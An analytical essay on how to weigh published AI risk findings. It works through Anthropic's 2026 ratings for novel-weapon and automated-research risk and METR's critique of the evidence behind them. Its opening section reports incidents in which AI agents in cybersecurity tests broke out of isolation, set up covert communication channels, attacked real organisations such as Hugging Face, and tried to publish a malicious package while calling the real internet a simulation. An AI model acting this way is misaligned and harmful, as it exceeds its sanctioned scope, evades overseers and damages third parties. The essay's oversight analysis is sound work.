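In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which made extensive efforts to publish a malicious package in a public software library.

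In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If it had sincerely mistaken the internet for a test, better labelling might have prevented the attack. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

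A good way to learn from an incident is to change one detail, run the model again from that point, and see whether the supposed cause makes a difference. The method works only for AI agents, because a human criminal's decisions can't be rerun under the same conditions. Investigators may also learn little from one transcript about how the model behaves elsewhere, so it helped that Anthropic published the transcript for others to analyse.

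In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the rating to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web quotes the company as attributing the increase to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

Raising the rating was the right response, but the labels do not say how much the risk has changed. An invented calculation shows how much one incident could matter. Suppose evaluators are 95% sure of a threat model that predicts an incident of this kind in 1% of years. If the threat model is wrong, such incidents happen in 20% of years. Then one happens. The probability that the threat model is right falls to:

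0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 49%

In an earlier example, the chance of harm was 1 in 10,000 if the threat model was right and 1 in 100 if it was wrong. With 95% confidence in the threat model, the total chance of harm was about 1 in 1,700. With confidence down to 49%, it rises to about 1 in 190, even though the two original estimates are the same. A year without an incident would have raised confidence only from 95% to 96%.

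### Undetected and unreported cases

Developers do not see every incident, even when their own systems cause it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July and connected its agents to the breach the next day. OpenAI could search its own agents' records, but no developer has complete records of a criminal who uses several companies' models or a downloaded one.

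Uneven detection also distorts the recorded mix of attackers. Suppose novices and states each make 100 attempts, and a developer catches 20% of the novices' attempts and 2% of the states'. The developer would record 20 novice cases and two state cases, and a threat model built from those records would treat novices as ten times as active as states.

Developers can estimate how many cases they miss by having two teams search the same records independently. If one team finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The true number is likely higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious cases.

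Developers then choose what to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to calculate how often each kind of attack occurs. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well partly explain this, but attackers also had less time to misuse these models than the older ones, since SiliconANGLE dates the introduction of Mythos Preview to April.

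Outside investigators see more, but the company still limits what they can see. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. A small part of the agents' communication was missing from their data. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

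METR also discloses that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editorial decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. In its earlier assessment of four companies, METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR probably had to offer this to get access, but it means readers cannot tell whether a missing company declined to take part or left because of what the assessors found.

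The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is unlikely. Suppose a regulator tolerates an average of one successful attack every 1,000 years. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, it would need about 3,000 years without a successful attack, during which neither the attackers nor the technology changed. Incident records are much more useful for common harms, such as fraud, and for the early steps that a rare catastrophe would share with lesser attacks.

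### When an incident should reopen a finding

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to revise its assumptions before July. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the software store to communicate. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

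After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed their credentials, blocked the vulnerability they had used and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents found another way to communicate the next day. OpenAI had fixed one flaw but still assumed that agents sharing this store would stay isolated. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the message board.

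A rule based on assumptions would have caught this earlier than one based on damage:

An event at any developer should reopen a finding if it shows that one of the finding's assumptions is false, follows a route that the finding's scenarios left out, or falls outside the predicted range, even if the event caused no harm.

Under this rule, any finding that OpenAI's tests were safely isolated would have been reopened after the events of May, more than six weeks before the attack, or at the latest after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before it. The person responsible for the assumption should decide within days which claims depend on it and suspend those claims until someone has tested a replacement assumption. Fixing the flaw is not enough if another flaw could break the same assumption.

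The rule could produce too many alarms at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, many of which will try something forbidden. The company need not reopen the finding after a failed attempt if the finding allowed for such attempts and the safeguards worked as expected. It should still count failed attempts, because a sharp rise may push the number outside the predicted range. Including other developers' incidents also adds work, but the Hugging Face attack is relevant to any company that lets supposedly isolated agents share a service.

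Findings of inadequacy should be reviewed in the same way. A regulator who restricted a model on the assumption that novices lacked only knowledge should reconsider the restriction in light of the laboratory trial. The regulator may keep it because the trial used older models, but would have to give that reason and say what a trial with a current model would need to show.

Reopening one finding about a model does not overturn all the others. The Hugging Face attack bears most directly on claims about internal tests with reduced safeguards. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. That is substantial evidence about the product, though it comes from the company itself and from one type of task. A hundredfold reduction may still leave considerable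 risk at scale. If 1% of runs would otherwise compromise something, 100 in every million still would.

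## Judging a published finding: Anthropic's risk report of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models. This section examines two of those ratings in full. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the company gave a rating while admitting that it had no detailed threat model. For automated research and development, METR, which reviewed the argument from outside, agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

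Both findings mainly concern Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic cited the ratings to argue that continuing to develop and release its models passed a cost-benefit test for society.

### What Anthropic claimed about novel weapons

The attackers in this threat model are moderately resourced, such as a team with expert backing. They make and use a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. An AI model would help them roughly as a team of world-class specialists would, by suggesting, designing and refining ideas. Anthropic rated the risk as low because its models' capabilities were limited, "but with substantial uncertainty". It believed Opus 4.6 could not give substantial and catastrophically consequential help to a well-resourced group, or help novices do such difficult work.

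This is an inability claim, so it needs a good account of what attackers could get from the model. But Anthropic wrote in the same section that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the kinds of help that matter most. Without knowing what limits attackers, evaluators can't say which missing ability would make the model safe.

The claim mattered a great deal because Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that might help with a new weapon. It worried that doing so would hold back useful life sciences research.

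### What each test was meant to show

Anthropic listed seven pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it was meant to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions about harmless agents | Ability to invent a new weapon | 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Six short computing tasks | Ability to analyse and engineer pathogens | Passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper threshold on three |
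| Bioinformatics tasks | Ability to speed up biological research | 0.732, against 0.623 for experts (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| BioMysteryBench | Ability to solve hard analytical problems in biology | 0.615, against 0.573 for people |
| Virology trial | Whether PhD-level experts could work out how to rebuild a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average. At least 1.8 would count towards ruling out the danger |
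| Creative biology trial | Whether PhD-level experts could write worrying reports on new biological methods | No report worried every reviewer, but some worried some reviewers |
| Two days of expert red-teaming | Whether the model would help experts design new threats | Useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently original |

The first four results are not reassuring, because the model beat the human baseline in three of them and passed at least the lower threshold on every task in the other. But they don't show that the model is dangerous. Its creative biology score of 0.603 was more than four times the human score, but Anthropic called the test a weak signal and said it was unclear how the score related to any threshold. A critic who cites that score as proof of danger would have to say what score is dangerous and why.

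The virology trial is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. Protocols in the trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, about three times the rule-out criterion of 1.8. If failures occurred independently, about one protocol in six would have none at an average of 1.8, but only about one in 270 at an average of 5.6. Failures probably aren't independent, though, since a strong participant may make very few and a weak one a dozen. Attackers need only one protocol that works, so the lowest number of failures in any protocol would be more useful to readers than the average.

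The trial also has two larger limitations. Participants were trying to reconstruct a known virus, whereas this threat model is about weapons that don't exist yet. Anthropic's table also has no figure for experts working without the model. If those experts would have had ten critical failures in their protocols, the model helped a great deal even though the protocols written with it still failed. A team with a laboratory and several months could also find some of the failures by trial and error.

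The red-teamers' opinions are harder to interpret. They found that the model was good at summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but that it also flattered users, was overconfident, invented citations, and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. These faults would hinder novices most, because they can't tell when the model is wrong, but the attackers in this threat model have expert backing and could discard the bad ideas.

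### Which claim the evidence supports

The trial supports the narrow claim that experts with Opus 4.6 made serious errors when planning how to rebuild one difficult virus. The red-teaming gives some support to the broader claim that the model did not reliably produce original ideas for weapons. Neither rules out that the model could substantially help an expert team. Faster reading and a large supply of ideas might count as substantial help, but deciding whether they do requires a threat model.

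Anthropic's "low" rating may still be right, because the company also argued, and repeated in August, that an attempt, success and use are highly unlikely to occur together. This argument supports the rating better than the test scores do, but Anthropic based its overall assessment on its models' limited capabilities.

It could have worded the finding like this:

> In one trial, experts working with Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 5.6 critical errors when planning how to rebuild a difficult known virus. Other experts found that the model sped up their research but did not reliably offer original ideas. We do not know which kinds of help matter most to a team that wants to make a new weapon, so we cannot rule out that the model would help one significantly. We think a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely before our next report, mainly because few groups will try and most will fail. This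 also assumes that nobody steals the model, since a thief could restore dangerous knowledge that we removed from its training data.

This version keeps the rating but drops the inability claim. It also lets critics dispute specific claims about how many groups will try and how often they will fail.

### The four criteria for choosing threats

Anthropic had reasons for examining this threat even though it couldn't yet describe it in detail. An appendix to its report gives four criteria for deciding which threat models to prioritise:

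1. The possible damage and its likelihood are both high, or high in combination.
2. AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions.
3. The scenario survives a comparison with history. Attacks that have been rare or done little damage get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
4. Other factors favour it, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether the harm would come with little warning.

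Novel weapons do well on the first criterion because of the possible damage, and on the fourth because nobody could learn from a series of small failures. They do less well on the third because terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and casualties have been limited. Anthropic therefore needs a specific reason to expect AI to change this, and a reasonable candidate is that AI could act as a tireless team of expert advisers. The second criterion is the most awkward, since it is hard to show that AI has a clear role before working out what kind of help matters.

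These criteria are sensible for deciding what to study, because a company that waited for a finished threat model before looking at novel weapons might start too late. But a threat can meet all four whether a particular model is harmless or dangerous, so meeting them is no evidence for the rating. Anthropic was open about the weakness of its analysis, including the uncertainty in the rating itself and telling readers about the missing threat models.

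### A survey of 16 staff

The second finding is about AI models that can do research and development by themselves. Anthropic feared that very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems doing the work had dangerous goals. It rated the risk very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields.

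Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave that claim much support. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could have ruled out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher only if it had scored below 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

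METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 1% or at 45%, and a 45% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think anyone had been strongly pressured. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. Contacting all 16, or a random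 sample of them, would be fairer.

One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told in the opening line that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical of such surveys because its trials with software developers had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

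### Two gaps in the argument

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps. The first is that Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for every other field, reasoning that if AI could not yet automate AI research, it could not automate weapons or energy research either. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models with experts in several fields. Opus 4.6 beat human baselines on several biological tests in the same report, so readers can't simply assume that AI research will be automated first. Laboratory work may well delay the automation of biology, but Anthropic needed to say so.

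The second gap is more serious. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. If those jobs take up 80% of a research team's time and AI reduces that time to almost nothing, the team could work up to five times as fast, though a shortage of computing power might limit the gain.

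Anthropic's recommendations for the industry set the threshold at models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its evidence was mostly about full automation. The survey contained some information about acceleration, since staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling personal productivity doesn't mean that research progresses twice as fast, but the report needed to discuss these estimates.

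### A true conclusion and a supported one

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also shown METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which supported the same conclusion. Even with this material, METR thought it needed the outside evidence. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the published report.

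METR judged that Anthropic's conclusion was true, but that the evidence in the report did not give readers good reason to believe it.

The difference matters because a developer will use the same method again. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey like this one gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. If a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the survey, a reassuring result lowers that to 3.2%. The company says the risk is low and is probably right, but it would probably have been right without the survey. If the chance before the survey is 40% two years later, the same result lowers it only to 30%. A reader who trusted the method because its first answer was correct would be badly misled.

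METR's outside evidence has limits too. User reports accumulate only after a release, so they could not have supported the decision to release the model. They are also better evidence against full automation, which people would notice, than against faster research inside a few companies, which people might miss. This may be why METR marked itself "uncertain" about one step of the argument, the claim that a lack of full automation is enough to call the risk low.

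Anthropic could redact sensitive material from METR's review and could also veto its publication. It made no redactions and let a critical review appear, which is some evidence that it used its power fairly. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to hide. But the possibility of a veto could make a reviewer more cautious, and METR wants companies' control over future reviews limited to redactions.

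### Novel weapons after February

By April, Anthropic had better tests. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains a new virology trial, a trial built around a catastrophic biological scenario, and an automated test for novel weapons. The last test compared the model with people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the card, reports that the model's average performance was above the 75th percentile of this group but did not consistently match the 90th. This result is much easier to interpret than 0.603 against 0.14, though the test still measures only one skill.

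In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for novel weapons, even though the model could help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company said this judgement was much less clear than those for earlier models.

The August report again rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, according to a news item carried by Webull. But the threshold had changed. In February, it was whether a model could "significantly help" a group such as an expert-backed team. By August, as thezvi points out, it was only whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise". A model could meet the February threshold without meeting the August one. Anthropic may have good reason to prefer the narrower threshold, since almost any useful research tool helps experts. But readers who see "low" in both reports may not realize that Anthropic has stopped claiming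 that its models can't give such groups significant help.

Anthropic also put numbers on the argument from rarity. As thezvi reports them, each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used in a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker per decade. With ten attackers, the range becomes 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates thezvi mentions.

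The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. If such an attack did ten times that much harm, expected losses would be between $0.8 billion and $320 billion a year. People could reasonably call the lower figure low, but probably not the higher one. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too small, and asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. It should, but in February Anthropic lacked the detailed threat model needed to estimate that effect.

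MCNAIR (2026) reviewed the chemical and biological finding for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. It recommends that Anthropic develop new tests for novel weapons with outside partners, run more trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated test for this threat that it identifies dated from 28 May. Tests that are several models old may already be too easy, as the biology tests were in February.

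### Automated research after February

Anthropic raised its rating for automated research from "very low" in February's summary table to "low" in August, though ai.rud.is describes it as staying at "low". Anthropic was also less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

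The August report addressed some of METR's objections. To cover faster research without full automation, Anthropic used a threshold in its policy that a model crosses if AI doubles the pace of progress from before AI began to contribute. Anthropic believed AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. To address the objection about using AI research as a proxy, it looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and semiconductors. This was a start, though thezvi notes that the robotics estimate, a 10% acceleration, came from one interviewee.

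Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2, an unreleased model, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test is more concrete than asking colleagues for their opinions, but the verdict now depends on the 85% figure, which is also a judgement. Diagnosing a known problem is also a different skill from choosing what to study.

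The survey question from February had meanwhile become much less useful. According to thezvi, many engineers now thought that AI might fully replace junior staff within several months. In August, Anthropic claimed that AI could not replace its entire research staff, including senior people. That may well be true, but it leaves much less room for error than a claim that AI can't replace a beginner.

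A trust that can request an outside review of the August report had not done so when thezvi wrote. The report covers events only up to 15 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so anyone judging that model should start with its own system card and ask the same questions.

### A checklist for reading a finding

The questions apply equally to a finding that a system is unsafe.

| Question | Warning sign |
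|---|---|
| What exactly does the finding claim, about which models, and until when? | The rating has no definition or end date |
| Which decision does it support? | The developer would act in the same way whatever the rating |
| Who is the attacker, and which step is hardest for them? | The authors claim inability but have not worked out which abilities matter |
| What was each test meant to show? | The test concerns a known weapon and the claim concerns new ones |
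| What score would have changed the verdict, and who chose it? | Nobody set a threshold, or the model passed it and the verdict stayed the same |
| What would people have achieved without the model? | There is no comparison group |
| Could those surveyed have given an alarming answer, or a very reassuring one? | The lowest option covers everything from 0% to 50% |
| Did the authors check reassuring answers as carefully as alarming ones? | They followed up only one kind |
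| Does the evidence cover every part of the threshold? | The threshold includes acceleration and the evidence covers only full automation |
| Would the conclusion follow from the published evidence alone? | Reviewers agree with it for reasons of their own |
| Who reviewed it, what did they see, and who could stop publication? | The developer chose what to show and could veto the review |
| Has the wording of the threshold changed since the last report? | The rating is the same but answers an easier question |
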